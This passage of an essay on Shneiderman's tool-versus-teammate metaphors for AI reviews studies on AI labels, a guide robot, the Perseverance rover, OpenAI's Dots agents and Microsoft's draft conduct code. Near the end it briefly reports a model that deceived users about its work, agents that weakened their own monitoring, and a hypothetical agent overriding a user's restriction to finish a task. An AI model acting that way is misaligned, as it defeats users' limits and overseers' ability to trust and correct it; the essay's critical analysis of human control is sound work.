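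Some of the other classifications are also debatable. The researchers classed a clothes-folding robot as a tele-bot because it could see and grasp clothes. Its inventor would show it how to fold and then leave it to work, but a tele-bot in Shneiderman's sense has an operator who directs it.

The exercise may also have contributed to the children's preference for tools. The storyboard included prompts about how they would train the machine, what mistakes it might make and how it would recover from them. Those prompts encourage a child to imagine a machine that people correct. In two earlier sessions, the children had trained image-recognition software themselves. The study also took place at Shneiderman's university, and Hernisa Kacorri, who co-wrote it, has also written with him about human involvement in AI. Another group might sort the same drawings differently, although none of this makes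 the study's sorting wrong.

The children didn't start from the metaphors. The researchers applied the pairs afterwards, so the study shows that the pairs can describe designs but not that choosing a metaphor leads to a different design.

### The same work from a "tool" or an "employee"

One large study has tested the claim that tools give better results, though it changed only a label. Wiles, Hsu and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,261 managers in finance and human resources for *Putting AI on the Org Chart*. Thirty-one percent said their leaders present AI as an employee or teammate, and 23% said their organisation lists AI agents on its organisational or workflow charts.

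In the experiment, managers reviewed five documents containing deliberate errors. Finance managers checked budgets and human-resources managers checked job descriptions. Wiles and colleagues presented the same documents as coming from an AI tool the managers had used, an AI employee or a human employee.

Across the whole sample, the label had no statistically significant effect on any of the main outcomes. But among managers whose organisations already listed AI agents on their organisation charts, the "AI employee" label reduced the share of errors they caught by 7 percentage points compared with the "tool" label. That is a drop of about 16%, which implies a fall from roughly 44% to 37%. Their requests for additional review rose by 22 points. They also assigned 9 points less of the responsibility to themselves and 8 points more to the AI.

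An example in the MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy's *Adding AI to the Org Chart* supports Shneiderman's concern that agent language obscures who is responsible. It describes a manager whose organisation has an AI agent called Kevin. When something goes wrong, people there ask, "Why did Kevin make a mistake?" The question leaves out the person who gave Kevin the job and the person who approved the result.

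This finding calls for caution, though. The affected group was about 290 of the managers surveyed, or fewer than 100 per label if they were evenly divided. Their organisations were more often large and more often in technology or finance, so something other than the chart may explain why they responded differently. The labels also differed in more than one way. The AI employee had a name, Alex-3, but the tool didn't. Managers were also told that they had used the tool themselves, which may have made its documents feel like their own work. A fairer comparison would name both or neither and say in each case who had asked for the documents.

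The extra requests for review complicate the result further. If a second reader caught the errors that the manager missed, the final document could be just as good, though it would take more work to produce. The experiment measured what each manager did, not the quality of the final document.

Other experiments are more favourable to the teammate metaphor, at least in how people feel and behave. In the 1996 study by Nass, Fogg and Moon, people who thought of the computer as part of their team rated its information more highly and were more open to its influence, which is an advantage if the computer is right. *Two Many Cooks* (2021) describes work by Walliser and colleagues in which people communicated less with autonomous teammates than with human ones, but communicated more with an agent when they regarded it as a teammate rather than just a tool. Extra communication can help a team cope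 when its workload changes, but it also takes time.

A machine's behavior may matter more than its voice. In *Building Better Human-Agent Teams*, Westby, Radke and colleagues (2023) had 20 teams solve a problem with an agent they could only hear. The agent's helpfulness affected the team's performance and how much people trusted it. Whether its voice sounded human had no significant effect on trust or on how intelligent people thought it was. With only 20 teams, the study could easily have missed a modest effect of the voice. It also presented the agent to every team as a teammate, so it did not test whether people would respond differently to an agent presented as a tool.

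People don't always adopt the role that an experimenter gives a machine, either. In *Bounded Normative Equivalence in Human-AI Cooperation* (2026), some participants played a cooperation game in a group with a member labelled as AI. They considered it trustworthy and part of the team, but saw it more as a tool than a teammate. Most said they wouldn't blame it for failures. The managers in the office experiment did shift responsibility to the AI, perhaps because their organisations had given it an official position. But the game compared an AI label with a human one, so it can't show how participants would have responded to the label "tool".

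### Following a robot or telling it what to do

Designers can change the machine itself, rather than only its label, so that users can change their own role while using it. Kamikubo, Kayukawa and colleagues (2025) studied this in *Beyond Omakase* with a suitcase-shaped robot that guides blind people. The robot finds its own way to a destination while the user holds the handle. "Omakase" is Japanese for leaving the decisions to someone else, as most such robots require their users to do.

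Thirteen blind people walked four routes with the robot through a busy museum in Japan. They could switch between three modes at any time. In Omakase Mode they followed the robot. In Monitor Mode they asked it questions, such as whether people were ahead. In Boss Mode they gave it commands or spoke to bystanders themselves. Actors blocked the path on each route, because robots like this often stop when a crowd leaves them no safe way through.

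Participants changed modes to suit the situation. When people standing still blocked the way, 89% of the switches from Omakase Mode were to Monitor Mode, and 89% of the switches from Monitor Mode were then to Boss Mode. Participants typically asked what was wrong, learned that someone was in the way and said "excuse me". When the people nearby were walking, 79% of the switches from Monitor Mode were back to Omakase Mode, since the path soon cleared by itself.

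In interviews afterwards, all 13 wanted both Monitor Mode and Boss Mode, and nine also wanted to be able to follow the robot. They wanted control over some things but not others. Ten preferred to take the lead in asking bystanders for help or information. One thought bystanders would know better than the robot whether they were in a queue. Another said humans should make the decisions as long as they understand the situation. But some wanted the robot to play a sound in a crowd, because calling out was embarrassing.

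The participants also wanted explanations. One said that the robot's zigzags would worry her less if it told her it was avoiding people, which is close to Shneiderman's test of comprehensibility. But she wanted a say in the decisions as well as explanations, and on one route she told the robot to walk along the edge of the walkway.

The study is good evidence that a fixed role can be too restrictive, but it doesn't show that Boss Mode gets people to their destination faster or more safely, because Kamikubo and colleagues didn't compare journeys with and without it. They also blocked the route deliberately, so somebody had to intervene. An experimenter walked behind the robot and answered questions on its behalf, and a real system might give worse answers. Each person used the modes for only one session. One participant expected to rely less on Omakase Mode with practice, but users of reliable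 automation often become less attentive, so reliance might rise or fall in a longer trial.

### Comparisons that are still missing

None of these studies compares all four pairs on equal tasks with equally capable machines, and no other experiment seems to. The writing study comes closest to such a comparison for agents and tools, but it didn't measure the quality of the stories. The office experiment tested a label, not a tele-bot. None of the studies compares assured autonomy with a control center. Comparisons of robots with tablets are relevant to the fourth pair, but they mostly record people's reactions after a short session.

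A proper test of which design works better would need many participants. Suppose 80% of travellers find the right gate with a talking robot and 85% with a kiosk. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5% significance level, researchers would need about 900 people per design. Testing both sides of all four pairs would take about 7,200 people. Studies with 18 writers or 20 teams can show how people react to a design, but they are too small to detect a difference of that size in how well it works.

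Making the machines equally capable would also leave part of Shneiderman's claim untested. He thinks the tool metaphor helps because it leads designers to work on displays and controls instead of a face and a voice. If researchers give both versions the same software and information, they measure only the effect of presentation. To test his claim about designers, they would have to give many teams the same brief, budget and deadline, ask half to build a teammate and half to build a tool, and let users try the results. The products would differ in what they could do, and that difference would be part of the finding.

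## Systems that belong on both sides

Real systems are hard to sort by Shneiderman's labels because they often fit several at once. In its review of his book, HFES notes "considerable overlap" between the four pairs.

In his chapter on teammates and tele-bots, for example, Shneiderman lists microscopes among the familiar supertools, then later illustrates the tele-bot with a remote microscope that pathologists use to study tissue samples from another place. The two could be the same instrument, used from different locations. If a hospital connected ten of these microscopes to a room where a supervisor assigned samples and watched for faults, each would also be part of a control center. Shneiderman puts cameras, dishwashers and pacemakers together in a list of "supertools or active appliances", and he hopes that designers will build tele-bots that users appreciate as supertools.

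The labels overlap because they describe different properties, and a machine can have almost any mixture of them. Software counts as an agent largely because of how its makers present it. "Teammate" describes a social role, "tele-bot" usually implies distance, "assured autonomy" describes a method of earning trust, and "social robot" refers to appearance and manner.

Even the two terms in a pair don't exclude each other. A rescue drone can have an operator a kilometre away and still warn the team about its battery, as a good teammate would. A control center can supervise trucks with brakes that engineers have already tested for millions of hours. A rescue service that hears the drone called a tele-bot therefore knows that someone directs it, but not how closely the operator has to watch it or what it will do if she looks away.

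### Five questions

Designers can get more information by asking five separate questions about a system:

- Who sets the goal?
- Who chooses the steps?
- Who can see and stop the action in time?
- Who answers for it?
- What does the system present itself as?

If people set the goal or choose the steps, that answer falls on the equipment side of Shneiderman's pairs, and if the machine does, it falls on the actor side. The question about responsibility works differently because only people and organisations can be held responsible. The answer depends on whether everyone involved could name the same person or organisation beforehand. On the last question, a system that looks and sounds like a vehicle or a control panel is on the equipment side, and one with a name and a personality is on the actor side.

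### A rover on Mars

Shneiderman considers NASA's Mars rovers an excellent combination of human control and automation, and insists that they aren't teammates. NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL) in California operates the newest rover, Perseverance, which landed in February 2021.

Nobody can steer the Perseverance rover with a joystick. Mars is about 225 million kilometres away on average, according to JPL's *NASA's Perseverance Rover Completes First AI-Planned Drive on Mars* (2026), so a radio signal takes about 12.5 minutes to arrive. If the rover photographed a dangerous rock and an engineer sent a stop command the moment she saw the picture, the command would reach Mars 25 minutes after the rover took the picture. At its usual self-driving speed of about 93 metres an hour, the rover would have travelled another 39 metres by then. Its navigation software looks only about 15 metres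 ahead, according to JPL's *NASA's Perseverance Mars Rover Ready to Roll for Miles in Years Ahead*, so the rover would have had to deal with the rock by itself long before the command arrived.

People and software therefore divide the work. Semafor's *Mars rover reaches new milestone* (2025) reports that scientists choose the destinations. Specialists called rover planners turn these into a route marked with waypoints, usually no more than 100 metres apart. They can also mark areas the rover must avoid, and a NASA map of one drive shows "keep-in zones", the only areas where the software may choose its own path. Within these limits, the software looks for obstacles and steers the rover around them.

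The Mars rover Perseverance has covered about 90% of its distance autonomously, compared with about 6.2% for the older rover Curiosity, according to IEEE Spectrum's *Perseverance Smashes Autonomous Driving Record on Mars* (2026). *Roving on the Edge* (2026), by Maimone, Verma and colleagues, who work on the rover at JPL, puts Perseverance's share above 90% after 42.3 kilometres of driving, up to 11 December 2025.

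Their breakdown by driving mode gives a lower figure. The rover covered 75.28% of the distance in its standard self-driving mode, in which it finds its own way around hazards. It covered another 23.42% by following a path sent from Earth, and 0.61% in a third mode, in which it checks the ground and stops at an obstacle instead of going around it. The 90% figure must therefore use a looser definition of autonomous driving or leave out some of the distance. The 75.28% figure is a better measure of how much of the driving the rover planned for itself.

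Individual days also differed widely from the average. On 19 June 2025 the rover drove a record 411.7 metres and chose its own path for 98% of that distance. On a slippery hill called Summerland Trail, though, many drives ended early because the wheels lost their grip. The planners noticed rocks poking out on the northern side, guessed that the ground there was firmer, and drove the rover there across the slope, sometimes backwards.

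The planners also decide when the rover should stop itself. The rover measures its progress by comparing successive camera images, a method that has worked 99.83% of the time. Then the rover reached 75 metres of ground so featureless that the method failed 34 times, 42% of all the failures in the mission. The software halted two drives. For the next one, the planners weakened this safeguard by switching off the usual protection and requiring only one successful measurement every 20 metres. This was a sensible use of human control, because they knew from the design specifications that the rover could still free itself after spinning its wheels for that distance, and the ground seemed firm.

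Software has since begun to do some of the planners' work too. For two drives in December 2025, of 210 and 246 metres, Anthropic's Claude models studied images taken from orbit and set the waypoints, and another program found the way along the route. People still chose each destination, and engineers did the final check of more than 500,000 variables by running the commands through a virtual copy of the rover before sending them.

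### A Dot in an inbox

Dots are personal agents that OpenAI launched in September 2026. Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse* that they became available to OpenAI's $20-a-month subscribers on 2 December. Dots can browse the web, send email and make purchases, depending on which accounts the user connects. Each Dot has its own cloud computer and can keep working after the user closes the app.

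Users set many of the goals. Someone looking for a flat can give her Dot a budget and a list of requirements and have it watch the listings. But OpenAI also promises that Dots will find ways to help "before you ask". In its *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT*, a Dot notices that a TV the user bought a few weeks ago is now $300 cheaper. It checks the shop's price-match policy and starts a refund request once she approves. She makes the final decision, but she didn't set the goal of getting a refund. Pattie Maes wanted this kind of initiative from agents in 1997, and some people plainly like it. Ortiz (2026), in *Dots opens up*, describes herself as one of the biggest sceptics about agents. She set up a Dot without giving it a task and was amazed by what it noticed.

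The Dot usually chooses the steps. *OpenAI Unveils Dots, a Paid Work-Focused AI Agent, at Dev Day* (2026) describes a test by the journalist Casey Newton, whose Dot found the lease, searched city websites and checked budget documents to help complete an insurance broker's document.

OpenAI has built several controls that Shneiderman would recognise. Keverenge (2026), in *OpenAI brings its always-on Dots AI agents to ChatGPT Plus users worldwide*, explains that users approve every purchase made through ChatGPT Wallet, the company's payment feature. The profile of each Dot, OpenAI's always-on agent, lists what it is doing, what it is monitoring in the background and what it has finished. According to Ortiz, a new activity view also lets users stop or redirect a task. OpenAI's *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026) also describes custom rules and a separate check before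 a Dot acts.

A user can stop a search for flats that has run all afternoon, but an email needs approval before it is sent. How often ChatGPT asks for approval depends partly on the user's settings. For connected apps in general, OpenAI describes options ranging from "always ask" to "allow all actions", which it says carries elevated risk. Not every option is available for every app.

Responsibility is harder to assign. Someone who approves a purchase can expect to pay for it. But Kicker also declined a radio programme's invitation because it clashed with Newton's schedule. If Kicker had misread the calendar, Newton would have had to apologise to the producer, even if the mistake came from OpenAI's software.

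OpenAI presents Dots using metaphors from both sides of Shneiderman's pairs. Its pictures show fuzzy, colourful characters, and in CBS News' *Sam Altman unveils "dots," OpenAI's new AI personal agent*, the company's chief executive compares a Dot to a film-inspired "AI helper that always has your back". But the headings of OpenAI's *Introducing dots* include "Dots are an extension of you" and "You're always in control", which fit the supertool metaphor.

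The character may also make the software seem more uniform than it is. Forlini reports that OpenAI now sends different tasks to different models to save computing power. A user who finds that Kicker is careful with calendars may have learned about only one of several models.

### Which answers fall on which side

| Question | Perseverance | Side | A Dot | Side |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who sets the goal? | Scientists on Earth | Equipment | The user, though the Dot also proposes goals | Both |
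| Who chooses the steps? | The rover for about 75% of the distance, within limits that people set | Mostly actor | The Dot, within the user's rules | Mostly actor |
| Who can see and stop the action in time? | The rover during a drive; people before and after it | Both | The user for actions she must approve; otherwise only if she is watching | Both |
| Who answers for it? | NASA and JPL | Equipment | The user and OpenAI, with an unclear boundary between them | Equipment, but unclear |
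| What does it present itself as? | A vehicle to its operators; JPL's publicity calls it a "six-wheeled scientist" | Mostly equipment | A helper with a name and a character | Mostly actor |

A Dot and the rover are closer than their labels suggest when it comes to stopping an action. A Dot has to ask before it buys a light bulb through ChatGPT Wallet, while the rover goes around a boulder without asking. If asking permission were enough to make a system a tool, a Dot would sometimes fit that label better than the rover.

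Shneiderman has a good reply, because he allows people and software to have control in different time frames. The planners decide every day where the rover should go and where it must not go, and they can test the commands first, even though they don't choose each turn of the wheels. They also have the time and training for this work. Maimone and colleagues count up to 60 engineers on the team that operates the rover's driving, arm and sampling systems. A Dot's user may give it a few seconds between meetings, and people supervise reliable software badly even when it is their job. Identical controls would therefore give her less control in practice than the planners have.

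The goals differ too. A rover has either reached a certain rock or not, but "save me money" doesn't specify which subscriptions the user would miss or how much of her time a refund is worth. The questions are more useful than the label "agent" for finding where a Dot's design needs work. The most urgent problem is probably with actions that are quick, hard to undo and exempt from approval, and making the character friendlier or plainer wouldn't fix it.

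### Control through an agent's conduct

A company can also try to keep a model under human control by training it to behave in certain ways, whatever its interface looks like. In September 2026 Microsoft published a draft Humanist AI Code of Conduct for its own models. The 37-page document is meant to keep people in meaningful control of superintelligence, AI far more capable than humans, according to Revell (2026) in *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount*. Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft AI, calls it a constitution of sorts for future models in Deccan Chronicle's *Microsoft Drafts Code Of Conduct To Keep Its AI Under Human Control* (2026).

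*Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control*, an article in the education technology magazine THE Journal, describes a draft that ranks human control above capability, autonomy and finishing a task. The draft requires models to accept shutdown and to fail a task rather than work around the rules.

Suppose a user asks an agent to cancel her gym membership. The gym's website requires a code sent to her phone, and she has forbidden the agent to read her messages. An agent that had learned only to finish tasks might find the code in a backup of those messages. An agent following Microsoft's rule would stop and report that it couldn't cancel the membership. She would have to cancel it herself, but the agent would have obeyed her restriction, and she could decide whether to relax that restriction next time.

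This serves much of Shneiderman's aim. In February 2020 he expected his combination of automation and human control to support people's mastery, creativity and responsibility. A model that reliably obeys both rules is more controllable, because people can stop it, and more predictable, because it won't break a restriction to reach its goal.

The two rules help less with comprehensibility. A model that accepts every shutdown command can still produce a convincing report with a serious mistake, and nobody will give the command unless they notice the mistake. People would still need the displays, previews and records that Shneiderman recommends. The rules also contribute little to mastery or creativity, because they don't give users new skills.

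They also depend on training that may fail. OpenAI abandoned its model GPT-6.1 Astra in September partly because it regularly deceived users about what it had and hadn't done. If a model like that broke a rule, it might also report that it had obeyed. OpenAI also disclosed that some of its agents had weakened their own monitoring, which raises the same worry. The lock on the self-cleaning oven that Shneiderman approves of is safer because it works whatever the rest of the oven does. An approval screen for purchases can work like the lock if the payment system enforces it and the agent can't change it. Designers who can build such a barrier shouldn't rely on the agent's good conduct alone.

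When Microsoft published the draft, it had not yet used the text in training. It plans to use a revised version to guide its models from 2027. There are no results to judge so far.

Even if Microsoft's rules work, they still rely on a metaphor. They treat the model as an agent that could pursue a goal against its user's wishes, whereas a tool such as a dishwasher doesn't need to be trained to accept being switched off. The rules resemble Klein and colleagues' "Basic Compact", under which a teammate signals when it can't continue. Microsoft is pursuing something close to Shneiderman's goal with an idea from the literature on teammates.

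The company's wider ambitions seem closer to his. Microsoft AI's *Towards Humanist Superintelligence* describes systems that are mostly specific to one domain and work within limits, without "high degrees of autonomy". It is easier to write rules for a narrow system because it can surprise people in fewer ways, but it would be less useful for the miscellaneous errands that people give to a Dot.

### The sidekick

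Some designers have looked for a single metaphor that covers both sides. Bruni, Freiman and Riddle (2023), in *Beyond the Tool vs. Teammate Debate*, propose the sidekick, a character like Batman's butler Alfred who does some of the work and makes the hero's own work easier. They found the debate over tools versus teammates "quite sterile" when they had to build systems for the US military.

The team started with three principles for a good butler, who learns his employer's preferences, anticipates his needs and remains discreet. After reviewing more than a dozen projects and voting, they settled on six design principles. A sidekick should take over chores that don't need a human brain, fit the user's way of working, earn trust by being open about its limits, and collect feedback to improve. It should also be simple rather than clever, and show each user information that suits her and her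 situation. The user stays in control and can switch the automatic help on or off.

Bruni and colleagues describe three prototypes. ALFRED searches hundreds of thousands of documents for an army intelligence analyst and summarises the important parts. CHEWBACCA is a pair of augmented-reality glasses that shows inexperienced aircraft mechanics step-by-step instructions and the tools they need. MAVERICK turns huge amounts of data from missile-defence simulations into charts.

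Before this proposal appeared, Shneiderman had already wondered in his book whether designers could deliver a perfect "sidekick" or whether users would be misled and disappointed. But he also asked whether people could have both the control of a tele-bot and the helpfulness of a teammate, and the off switch is a reasonable start toward combining them.

CHEWBACCA would satisfy Shneiderman most easily, because it is close to a very good manual that shows the official diagrams along with other mechanics' tips and leaves the repair to the mechanic. ALFRED's butler-like discretion causes more trouble, because the analyst may never learn about a document that the software quietly ranked too low. An administration panel gives some insight into how ALFRED works, but a busy analyst may not open it. ALFRED also treats everything the analyst does as feedback, including marking a document to read later.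 She might mark one because she distrusts it, and the software could treat that as a sign that she wants more like it. Shneiderman made a similar objection to adaptive menus in 1997.

With a sidekick, it is fairly clear who sets the goals and who carries out the steps, since the user leads and the software takes over chores. But none of the six principles assigns responsibility. If CHEWBACCA misjudges which stage a repair has reached and a new mechanic follows the wrong instruction, the navy still has to decide whether the mechanic, his supervisor or the manufacturer should have caught the error.

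The sidekick metaphor is also looser than it seems, because designers could apply it to quite different systems. Robin and Hermione Granger are useful to their heroes partly because they argue with them and sometimes act without permission. A system that did the same would be quite different from one that behaved like a discreet butler.

Bruni and colleagues say the metaphor led them to ideas that earlier approaches could not have reached, but they didn't have another team design the same products without it. They acknowledge that they studied only demanding settings with one person and one machine, and that they had not yet compared their approach with other frameworks. "Sidekick" is a trademark of Aptima, the company where two of them work. The six principles may well be good advice, but most of them would be just as useful to someone building a supertool.

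### Why Shneiderman still wants a metaphor

Shneiderman's best argument for keeping metaphors is that designers need them before a system exists. The five questions may describe an existing rover or Dot better than any label, but at a first meeting there is nothing to inspect, and people need some picture of what they are going to make. In his 2021 essay, Shneiderman says he wants to change how people "imagine, talk about, and design AI systems", and imagining comes first. In his book, he complains that many designers take human teams as their model and never consider an alternative.

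The argument is plausible, though there is little evidence that metaphors change designs. Once a company has drawn a fuzzy character, named it and had its chief executive introduce it on stage, the last of the five questions is settled and hard to reopen. Similarly, a team thinking about Alfred the butler might naturally adopt the principle "Remain discreet", which would be odd for a control panel because its purpose is to show people what is going on.

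But a metaphor can't replace the questions, because designs based on the same metaphor can answer them very differently. OpenAI's film-inspired helper comes with approval screens and a stop button, but another company could give an equally charming helper neither. A design that starts from equipment can also leave people unsure who is choosing the steps. The rover's engineers address this by naming each driving mode for what the rover may do. "AVOID_ALL" lets it find its own way around hazards, and "GUARDED" makes it stop when something blocks the path. OpenAI's labels "always ask" and "allow all actions" are similarly plain. A design team could write labels like these at its first meeting, before deciding whether the product should have a face.
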